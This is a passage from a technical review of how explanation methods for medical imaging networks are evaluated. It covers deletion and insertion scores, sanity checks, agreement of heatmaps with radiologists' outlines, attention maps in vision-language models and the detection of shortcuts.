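| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods score from 0.346 to 0.358 and a random order scores 0.355. HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. A network that gave the same three probabilities to every scan would average one third across the three classes, so areas this close to 0.35 suggest that the black patches overwhelmed the rest of the scan almost immediately. With attention masking, a random order scores 0.512 and every method does clearly better, from 0.336 to 0.417. Someone who tested only with black patches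 might have concluded that all these explanations were worthless.

Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to fixed-intensity replacement, but their figures show the problem mainly with black patches. White patches were just as artificial, yet they separated Grad-CAM (0.332) from a random order (0.409).

The top-ranked method changes too. Gradient Attention Rollout leads with black patches, Grad-CAM leads with white patches and with the darkest value, and the two tie with attention masking. The differences are small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in all four columns, so the results from 116 scans don't show which is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is ahead when only the first 30 per cent of patches are counted (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM is ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621).

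The two methods that use attention alone produce the same map for every diagnosis. To compare the gradient methods with them more fairly, the team made versions of the gradient methods that averaged over the three classes. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than Last-layer Attention's 0.407, which suggests that much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from explaining a specific diagnosis.

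The study tested only one network, which classified just 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, and the paper gives two different attention-mask values for GMAR (0.412 in one place and about 0.445 in another). Poolpol and colleagues respond to the low accuracy by arguing that an explanation should be faithful to a weak model as well as a strong one. That follows from the definition of faithfulness, but the methods might still rank differently on a better network.

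### The choice of replacement, and some remedies

The problem also occurs outside transformers and MRI. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking by deletion score depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that this happens even with a linear model. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 10, so x₂ matters more. But adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score three times as much for x₁, so x₁ matters more by that test. Both results are correct because they describe different interventions.

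Insertion rankings changed much less with the replacement, but the reason Picard and colleagues found does not favour the test. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from anything in the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. A map can therefore do well on insertion by quickly making an abnormal image look more like the training data.

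One remedy is a gentler replacement. Blurring keeps the image closer to normal but leaves some of the evidence in place. ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills each hidden pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours and compares two orders of removal. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\left(f(X'_{\mathrm{LeRF},k}) - f(X'_{\mathrm{MoRF},k})\right)$$

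Here f is the network's probability for the class, and K is a set of fractions such as 20 and 40 per cent. For each fraction, that share of the pixels is filled in, starting with the least relevant in one image (LeRF) and the most relevant in the other (MoRF). Both images have the same amount of filling, so some of the damage from it should cancel out.

Another remedy is to replace the marked regions with realistic tissue. *IBO* (Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues, 2024) trained an image generator on healthy lymph-node tissue and used it to fill the regions that heatmaps marked as tumour. On a measure of visible difference from the original image, replacing the first region this way scored 0.038, compared with 0.070 for blurring it and 0.111 for filling it with black. The ranking of seven heatmap methods again depended on the replacement. XGrad-CAM ranked second with average grey and sixth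 with black.

Their evidence that painting ranks the methods correctly is much weaker. They treated the ranking by overlap with the tumour as the correct one. Painting placed five of the seven methods in the same positions as that ranking, and the best alternative placed three. But overlap measures plausibility, so agreement with it cannot validate a test of faithfulness. Five of the seven methods also had overlap scores between 0.644 and 0.648, so their order in the overlap ranking is close to arbitrary.

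Picard and colleagues tested existing replacements, including inpainting, on photographs and found that none both removed the information and kept the image normal. They propose generating, for each network, a replacement that produces no activity in the network's next-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off between the two goals.

Researchers can also remove the highlighted features from all the training images and retrain the network, an approach known as ROAR. The altered images then resemble those the new network was trained on. But the new network may rely on other features, so the result no longer describes the network that doctors would use.

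### Better placed maps that may be no more faithful

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues measured overlap and faithfulness on the same brain scans. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. Experienced radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained one network in the usual way and another with an extra penalty, called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which encourages the Grad-CAM map to move with the image, so that flipping the scan flips the map. The penalty improved overlap with the tumour outlines, even though training never used them.

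| Measure | Usual training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass accuracy (higher is better) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap scores rose, but the faithfulness scores disagreed, as insertion improved, deletion got worse and the removal score stayed the same. The team split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn. Insertion and deletion had standard deviations of about 0.06 to 0.07 between groups, which is more than either score changed with CGC, so the results are compatible with no change in faithfulness. Although deletion got worse on average, it improved from 0.69 to 0.41 for meningiomas, which are tumours of the brain's lining.

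The comparison is also weak because the insertion and deletion areas come from two different networks. If one network scored every image exactly half as high as the other, its deletion areas would be half as large without its maps being any more faithful. Akter and colleagues also used a single random seed, and they did not measure how well the maps moved with the image, although making them do so was the purpose of the extra training.

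In this dataset, a map that overlaps little with the tumour may accurately show what the network used. Both networks identified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94 per cent of the time, yet the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had shown that information outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice, can predict its type in these scans. If a network used such a shortcut, a faithful map would highlight areas outside the tumour.

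### Similarity of maps after a small change to the image

Consistency tests add slight noise to an image, compute the map again and compare the two. If E(x) is the map for image x and δ is random noise, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines the average change and a stability score as

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[d\big(E(x), E(x+\delta)\big)\right], \qquad \text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

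The function d is any measure of distance between maps, and a stability of 1 means the map never changed. The result depends on the choice of distance measure and the amount of noise.

Many researchers use the structural similarity index (SSIM) instead of a distance. It compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. In *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin images, Grad-CAM maps made before and after adding noise too slight to see had an average similarity of 0.758, and 24.8 per cent of 3,000 images fell below the study's threshold of 0.7. A dermatologist might therefore get a noticeably different map from a second photograph of the same mole. The difference could come from the explanation method or from the network itself, which may have switched to other evidence.

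### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network instead of the image. They computed a saliency map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that does not change cannot be explaining the learned weights.

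One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho\big(E_{\theta}(x),\, E_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the trained weights and θ′ for the scrambled ones. The calculation ranks the pixels of each map by importance and correlates the two rankings. A value near 1 suggests that the explanation depends little on what the model learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the team scrambled the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same maps however much of the network the team scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, and its maps did not change either. The unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the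 ribs and lung borders and could look convincing.

In a second version of the test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it memorised them. They argued that if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

Whether a method passed sometimes depended on the measure. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and its map of a bird still showed the bird after the team had scrambled several blocks of layers. The map's rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the team ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class, but dropped to zero when they took this into account. Although Grad-CAM passed, its maps for one network stayed about as close to the originals, by structural similarity, as those of the two methods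 that failed.

Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned new random noise each time would pass. Failing is stronger evidence that a method is unfaithful, but it too can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the randomized one. A hospital would learn more from running the weight test on its own network and scans than from a published list of methods that passed.

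### Scores for explanations of patient records

Explanations of tables of patient data need somewhat different scores. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, tested five methods on four public datasets about caesarean sections, diabetic retinopathy, breast cancer and early diabetes. They applied LIME and SHAP to the same kind of model, a random forest, and defined fidelity as

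$$\mathrm{Fid} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - |P_h(x_i) - P_M(x_i)|\right)$$

where P<sub>h</sub> is the forest's probability for patient i and P<sub>M</sub> is the probability that the explanation reconstructs. LIME scored between 0.79 and 0.89. SHAP scored 1.000 on all four datasets, but Qureshi and colleagues are careful to say that this was no victory. The version of SHAP for tree models produces contributions that add up to the model's output by construction.

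In the four-patch example, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong. The true contributions, 0.6 for the marker and 0.3 for the lesion, add up to 0.95 with the base of 0.05. Swapping the two contributions doesn't change the total, so an explanation that credits the lesion with the marker's influence would also have perfect fidelity. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) raise the same objection to scores that measure only how well an explanation reproduces the output.

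LIME and SHAP often ranked the most important features differently. The average rank correlation over their top five features was 0.66 for early diabetes but 0.08 for diabetic retinopathy. Since both methods were explaining the same forest, either at least one ranking was wrong or the two methods define importance differently. Qureshi and colleagues, like Di Martino and Delmastro, call agreement between methods "consistency".

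Their stability results also show that this score can mislead when read alone. TabNet, a neural network that selects features at each step, had the most stable explanations on the breast cancer data, with an average change of 0.0000, but it classified only 43 per cent of those patients correctly.

The team used two other scores for Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule. Precision is the share of patients covered by the rule who receive the same prediction, and coverage is the share of all patients to whom the rule applies. At the strictest setting for diabetic retinopathy, the rules had an average precision of 0.96, but each needed about 17 conditions and applied to about 1 per cent of patients. A doctor could rely on such a rule to describe the model, but could rarely reuse it for another patient.

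### Testing the scores themselves

A faithfulness score is hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation of a deep network's prediction. Some researchers avoid this problem by using models whose workings they can see. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on images of simple shapes. A tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels, so they could list which pixels it had used. They then tested four standard scores on these explanations.

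Two of the scores correlate an explanation's importance values with the change in output when a program hides the corresponding pixels. Perfect explanations should have scored 1 but averaged 0.79 and 0.78. On images with textured backgrounds instead of black ones, where hiding pixels creates stranger images, the averages fell to 0.30 and 0.49. Region perturbation gave 0.22 and 0.23. The fourth score, infidelity, should have been 0 but averaged about 6 on the images with black backgrounds and tens of millions on the textured ones.

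Some of these results are less serious than they look. Region perturbation reports an average drop in output, which cannot equal 1 even with the best ranking. (In the four-patch example, the correct order has a deletion area of 0.2375, and no order can reach zero.) The "perfect" explanations are also open to question. The tree had used those pixels, but the team weighted them by how well each question sorted the training data, which need not match their effect on one image's prediction. The much worse results on textured backgrounds, where hidden pixels stood out, are harder to dismiss because they came from the same scores.

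Domeniconi and colleagues built images of coloured shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the label. Networks classified the shapes with about 99 per cent accuracy, so the team took the shape's pixels as the correct explanation. They then produced explanation maps with ten methods and checked which scores rose and fell with the maps' true quality. Average Drop, a widely used score, came last. It measures how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted parts of the image, so a map that highlights everything gets the best possible result.

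The team also tested a deliberately useless map, with every pixel at 0.5 except one at 0 and one at 1. On ordinary photographs, it did about as well as real methods on Average Drop and on a combined score that included Average Drop, but it scored low on ROAD. The best metric overall was the team's own, ARCC, which combines ROAD with measures of compactness and self-consistency, although ROAD alone did about as well on a second synthetic dataset. Even with synthetic images, the correct explanation is known only approximately, because a network might recognise a filled square from its corners, in which case the rest of the square explains nothing.

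A realistic version of such a test for medical images needs lesions whose position researchers control. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* proposes creating them in brain MRI, because geometric shapes pasted onto healthy scans look little like disease. *Feature salience* warns that artificial lesions which stand out too clearly will make heatmaps look better than they are.

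### Two correct tests can still disagree

Better replacements and cleaner data would not make every faithfulness score agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight scores in a common form and argue that they test different statements about the model. For an explanation that names a set of features R, two of the scores are

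$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the network's output when R, the region named by the explanation, is removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only R is kept, and it should be small. Suppose a network outputs 0.95 whenever it can see the marker or the lesion, and 0.05 when it can see neither. An image contains both, but the explanation names only the marker. Removing the marker leaves the output at 0.95 because the lesion is still visible, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result. Showing only the marker also leaves the output at 0.95, so sufficiency is 0, the best result. Both calculations are right, because the marker is enough for this diagnosis but not necessary.

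Infidelity tests the numbers in a map instead of a set of features:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here φ lists the importance values and I is a random change to the image, so the formula compares the change in output that the map predicts with the change that occurs. We can apply it to the original four-patch network by hiding one patch at a time. The true values there are 0.6 for the marker and 0.3 for the lesion. A map that gives them 6 and 3 has the right order, but its values are ten times too large. Values of 0.44 and 0.46 are much closer to the true ones but put the lesion first. Deletion favours the first map and infidelity favours the second. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank explanations in opposite orders.

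They conclude that no score is correct for every purpose, and that whoever chooses one should justify the choice by how people will use the explanation. A developer who wants to know whether a network could reach its diagnosis without the marker needs comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the better test of whether the marker alone could trigger a diagnosis. Their argument applies to explanations that assign importance values or select features, including most heatmaps, but not to written rationales or similar past cases.

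Some disagreement between scores is still measurement error, as the black patches in the breast study show. Reporting many scores does not by itself separate this error from disagreement that arises because the scores measure different properties. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) used 24 metrics on 13 heatmap methods, including ten metrics for faithfulness alone. Averaging such metrics would mix measurements of several properties with several kinds of error.

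### What a score can be used for

These scores are most dependable for ruling explanations out. If scrambling the weights of a hospital's own network barely changes a map on that hospital's images, nobody should present the map as an account of what the network learned. If hiding the highlighted area affects the output no more than hiding random areas, the map has no demonstrated connection to the output, provided the same test can separate other maps from random ones. The test that used black patches in the breast study did not meet that condition.

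A score can also help a developer choose between explanation methods for one network. The developer should fix the replacement in advance, include a random order and report the uncertainty. Repeating the test with a second replacement takes little extra work, and if the ranking of the methods changes, the difference was probably too small or too fragile to act on. A deletion area of 0.34 means little on its own and cannot be meaningfully compared with an area from another network or paper.

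Scores become less informative once developers optimise for them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Good scores on these measures mainly show that the optimisation worked, so it is useful that the paper also reports others, including the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

Faithfulness scores also predict usefulness poorly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with ordinary images in which heatmaps helped people in two of three tasks. In those two tasks, the methods that helped least included some of those with the best deletion scores.

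## Technical tests of explanations on medical models

Heatmaps have usually done badly when researchers have tested them on diagnostic networks. They often miss the disease, and some hardly depend on what the network has learned. A map that misses the disease may still be faithful, because the network may have relied on something else. Experiments that alter the network or the image can help researchers tell whether a map is faithful. Such experiments have also confirmed that some heatmaps led researchers to shortcuts the network was really using.

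### Heatmaps against outlines of disease

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. One set has outlines of each pneumothorax (1,068 test films) and the other has boxes around areas of pneumonia (1,486 test films). At every possible cut-off for highlighting, they computed precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, and recall, the share of the marked region that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map.

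| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of outlines from other films | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Explanation methods are not trained on outlines, so a network that was is a hard standard to compare them with. The team also used a much easier standard, an average made by merging the outlines from the training and validation films into a single picture, which they used for every test patient. That picture contains no information about the individual patient, yet only XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, beat it. Grad-CAM did about as well as the average on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia.

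The average does well because many diseases tend to appear in the same places. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) therefore tests, for each finding, whether a map beats a baseline based only on where that finding usually occurs. On ChestX-ray14, maps did so for a minority of findings. This would mean little if nobody could beat the baseline, so the paper applies the same test to radiologists' outlines.

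Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, also compared heatmaps with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of test X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again. The team then scored the second group and seven heatmap methods against the original outlines. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet was generally the best combination, but on average its overlap with the original outlines was 26.6 per cent lower than the second group's, and its highest point fell inside them 29.4 per cent less often. The two groups of radiologists didn't agree closely either, and their highest average overlap for any finding was 0.720, for enlarged hearts.

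The gap varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2 per cent lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1 per cent higher. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular shapes, as expected from a 14 by 14 grid stretched over a film about 2,000 pixels wide. These figures may overstate how well a typical product would do, because the team averaged 30 networks, and a single network had lower overlap for all ten findings.

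One of the ten findings was support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The networks recognised these very well, with an AUC of 0.969. (The AUC is the chance that a network scores a random positive film above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Yet the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 35.7 per cent of the time, even though the team counted only films on which the network had correctly found one. The pneumothorax network that detects chest drains may therefore be using the drain even if its map shows no heat there. The networks in this test may also have inferred the devices from something else, such as how staff position a very ill patient.

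A heatmap can get a low overlap score because the network relies on a shortcut, which the heatmap shows correctly, or because the network uses the disease but the heatmap points elsewhere. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these happened. A hospital that rejects a network because its heatmaps miss the disease could therefore be rejecting a sound network.

Small lesions are especially difficult. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with experts' outlines of lesions in 49 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Their main measure was the Dice coefficient, twice the area shared by the map and outline divided by the sum of their areas.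 It averaged 0.13 for each method.

The highest point of the map fell on a lesion in six of 49 photographs for Grad-CAM and eight for HiResCAM, a difference that was not significant. Grad-CAM's highest point never fell on a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of the disease. Verma and colleagues did not compare the maps with an average mask or random points, so it is unclear whether either result is better than chance.

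### Scrambled and retrained networks

Arun and colleagues also ran the weight test that Adebayo and colleagues had tried on photographs. A method passed if its maps before and after the weights were scrambled were no more alike than maps of different films. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax films and two failed on the pneumonia films. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both.

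XRAI failed on both sets, although it had located disease best. It divides an image into regions by their appearance, and scrambling the network leaves those regions unchanged. This may be why its maps look sensible and why they change little after scrambling. SmoothGrad and Smooth Integrated Gradients average their maps over noisy copies of the image. On the pneumonia films, both located disease better with a random network than with a trained one.

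Arun and colleagues conclude that every method failed at least one criterion. This holds even when the standard for location is the average picture, because only XRAI beat it and XRAI failed the weight test. If the standard is instead a network trained on outlines, the conclusion follows from location alone, because all eight methods did worse than the network.

The team's other two criteria were whether maps stay similar when the same design is retrained and when a different design is used. On the pneumothorax films, the structural similarity between maps from two networks of the same design ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Two networks trained on outlines reached 0.976. Two networks can learn to use different features, so low similarity does not prove that a map is unfaithful. It is still a practical problem, because after a software update a radiologist might see the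 same diagnosis with a very different map and be unable to tell whether the network's evidence had changed.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested gradient-based saliency maps on X-rays of the arm and hand against four criteria of trustworthiness, including how accurately the maps locate abnormalities. They concluded that the maps are not trustworthy explanations (*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, 2024).

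### Four kinds of brain scan at once

Doctors often read several images of the same patient together, so a heatmap can be wrong about which image mattered as well as which location. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh tested 16 heatmap methods on networks that grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from four MRI sequences, each of which brings out different features of the same brain. One neurosurgeon told them that 90 per cent of the time spent on a scan goes to T1C, a sequence taken with a contrast agent.

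To find out how much a network relied on each sequence, the team set sequences to zero in every possible combination and recorded the network's accuracy. They then divided the accuracy among the sequences with Shapley values, the fair shares that SHAP also uses:

$$\varphi_m = \sum_{c \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|c|!\,(M-|c|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(c\cup\{m\})-v(c)\big)$$

Here v is the accuracy with a given set of sequences, c is any set that leaves out sequence m, and M is the number of sequences. Suppose there were only two sequences, T1C and FLAIR, and the network was right for 50 per cent of patients when given neither, 80 per cent when given T1C alone, 70 per cent when given FLAIR alone and 85 per cent when given both. T1C adds 30 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after FLAIR, so its share is the average, 22.5. FLAIR adds 20 or 5, so its share is 12.5. A faithful heatmap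 should put more heat on T1C than on FLAIR.

The team compared this ranking with the ranking in each heatmap and measured how much of the heat fell on the tumour in the sequences that mattered. Besides real scans, they used synthetic tumours whose appearance always matched the correct grade on T1C but matched it on FLAIR only with a set probability. None of the 16 methods met the team's two requirements for clinical use, which were to reflect how the network reached its decision and to help doctors judge whether it was right.

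The Shapley values are an imperfect standard because setting a sequence to zero gives the model out-of-distribution input, as hiding part of an image does.

Six neurosurgeons also rated how well the maps matched their own judgement. One gave 75 out of 100 to a map that marked the tumour well on FLAIR, and deducted marks because the surgeon thought it should have prioritised T1C. If the network had relied on FLAIR, the map was correct and the surgeon's objection was to the network.

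### Attention maps from vision-language models

When a vision-language model answers a question about an X-ray, developers often explain the answer with a heatmap of the model's attention weights. Sadanandan and Behzadan audited these maps in *Attention Without Grounding* (July 2026). They tested MedGemma, a medical model, as released and in two versions with extra training. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose one. Their controls were two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps.

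The researchers first measured how well the most attended parts of the image matched boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings on 637 films. The released MedGemma scored 0.037 for the radiologists' boxes and between 0.042 and 0.052 for boxes that the researchers had shifted or placed at random, so it attended slightly less to the findings than to other parts of the image.

The next test compared heatmaps from vision-language models with radiologists' exact outlines on 643 films. No method tested put more than 22 per cent of the heat inside the outlines.

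Finally, the researchers divided each film into a grid, usually of 256 squares, and covered one square at a time with grey. They recorded how much this reduced the model's preference for its original answer to map each square's causal importance. If attention explains the answer, the squares with the most attention should also be the most important. The table shows the rank correlation between the attention and importance maps, followed by the share of each map that fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

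| Model | Correlation of attention with importance | Importance inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, as released | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, extra training on five layers | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, extra training on all layers | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The MedGemma versions and Qwen3-VL had negative correlations, but their maps would mislead a doctor in opposite ways. MedGemma relied on the marked area more than its attention suggested. Qwen3-VL attended to the marked area, but covering it made little difference to the answer, so its map would falsely reassure a doctor. LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is no better, because the model barely used the image and gave the same answer without it 99.1 per cent of the time.

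All of these correlations are weak. When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they reported a rank correlation of 0.254 between its maps and occlusion maps for 2,510 ordinary photographs, and took this as evidence that it was more faithful than competing methods. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but even a favourable result on this kind of test can be far from 1.

The negative correlation also disappeared on VinDr-CXR, another dataset with radiologists' boxes. On 300 questions about its chest X-rays, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were between +0.053 and +0.061. Together, the results suggest that MedGemma's attention is nearly unrelated to what drives its answers. They do not show a reliable negative relationship.

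Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the models' heatmaps are at fault, not the tests, because the two classifiers passed. This is only partly convincing. One of the classifiers, a DenseNet, put 20.9 per cent of its heat inside the outlines, slightly less than the best MedGemma map. It passed because its maps did significantly better than shuffled ones, but some MedGemma maps did well by that standard too. In one version, the highest point of the map hit the outline 17.1 percentage points more often than in shuffled maps, compared with 12.5 points for the DenseNet. The paper also does not report how either classifier's maps correlate with causal importance, so it is unknown whether an ordinary Grad-CAM map would have passed the test that provides the strongest evidence against the vision-language models.

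The grid may have been too coarse for small findings. Grey squares can themselves disturb a model, although the researchers found no positive correlation when they used other fillings. The models in the table have only four to eight billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

A model may still use the diseased area of an image when its heatmap is poor. CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, does not expose its attention, so the researchers covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box had a much larger effect. On PadChest, the set with the 637 films, there was no clear difference.

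The audit did not cover written rationales, but LLaVA-RAD's insensitivity to the image is relevant to them too. Suppose a model answers that the heart is enlarged and cites the width of the heart's outline. If it gives the same answer without the image, the outline probably had little to do with that answer, however expert the rationale sounds. Removing the image is therefore an easy first check on a written rationale. Passing it is only weak evidence that the rationale is accurate, because a model can depend on the image and still give reasons that played no part in its answer.

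### A heatmap that led to a shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their negative ones came from ChestX-ray14, a dataset from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain.

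Heatmaps suggested what the networks were using. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that label the patient's left or right side, or arrows that appeared only on the positive films. Others highlighted the image edges. The team also trained image generators to make negative films look positive and vice versa. The generators altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also often added or removed the side markers.

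The team then tested the suspicion by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and changed significantly more than after swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the film also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks were using differences in patient positioning.

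This is good evidence that heatmaps can help developers. The maps narrowed everything visible on a film to a few things worth testing, and a false lead would have led only to another experiment. A doctor looking at one patient's map cannot run that experiment. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, report that hospital teams increasingly inspect heatmaps before deploying chest X-ray models, and warn that a plausible map can accompany a wrong prediction. In DeGrave's study, a hospital that happened to see only the maps with heat on the lungs could have approved the network.

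DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, partly because testing a network on outside data can miss shortcuts that also work there. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of the study's datasets. The results support searching for shortcuts before deployment, but heatmaps are only one way to search.

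### Finding shortcuts without heatmaps

A more direct method is to remove the part of the image that shows the disease and test whether the network can still make the diagnosis. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks on whole images, on images with only the lungs visible, and on images with the lungs blanked out. In one version, they blanked out a rectangle around the lungs to hide their shape too.

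A network trained on X-rays with this rectangle missing still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, a lung disease, and at least 0.85 for effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on whole X-rays also did better when the team hid the lungs than when they hid everything else.

Some of this could have been legitimate, because the heart lies between the lungs and fluid can show at their edges. The team therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read films prepared in the same way. Of 35 findings on films without lungs, the resident identified two, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. A simple regression using only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached AUCs of 0.60 to 0.77 for the five conditions. The networks may have used similar information from the rest of the films.

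Masking the lungs shows that a network can do without them, but it does not show what the network uses instead. SHAP maps helped by showing that one network used pacemakers as well as the heart itself to detect enlarged hearts. Pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts but do not cause them. On films with the lungs masked, however, the maps marked parts of the image border where the researchers could see nothing meaningful.

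Both approaches can miss a shortcut inside the diseased region. The same team trained networks to detect glaucoma in 1,345 eye photographs. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the hollow at its centre. With the disc hidden, the networks' AUC fell to 0.58 or lower, as expected if they used the disc. SHAP also marked the disc. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. That network was apparently responding to size, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. A heatmap that marks the disc cannot show whether a network is using size or actual signs of glaucoma.

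Some shortcuts, such as an image's sharpness or contrast, have no location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one such property. If one of these "detectives" can separate the COVID-19 films in a dataset from the others, a diagnostic network could use that property as a shortcut. The method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Because it tests the data, developers can use it to find shortcuts before they build a diagnostic network. It does not show whether a particular network uses a shortcut, and it covers only the properties that someone has thought to test.

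### Results that depend on the network or the method

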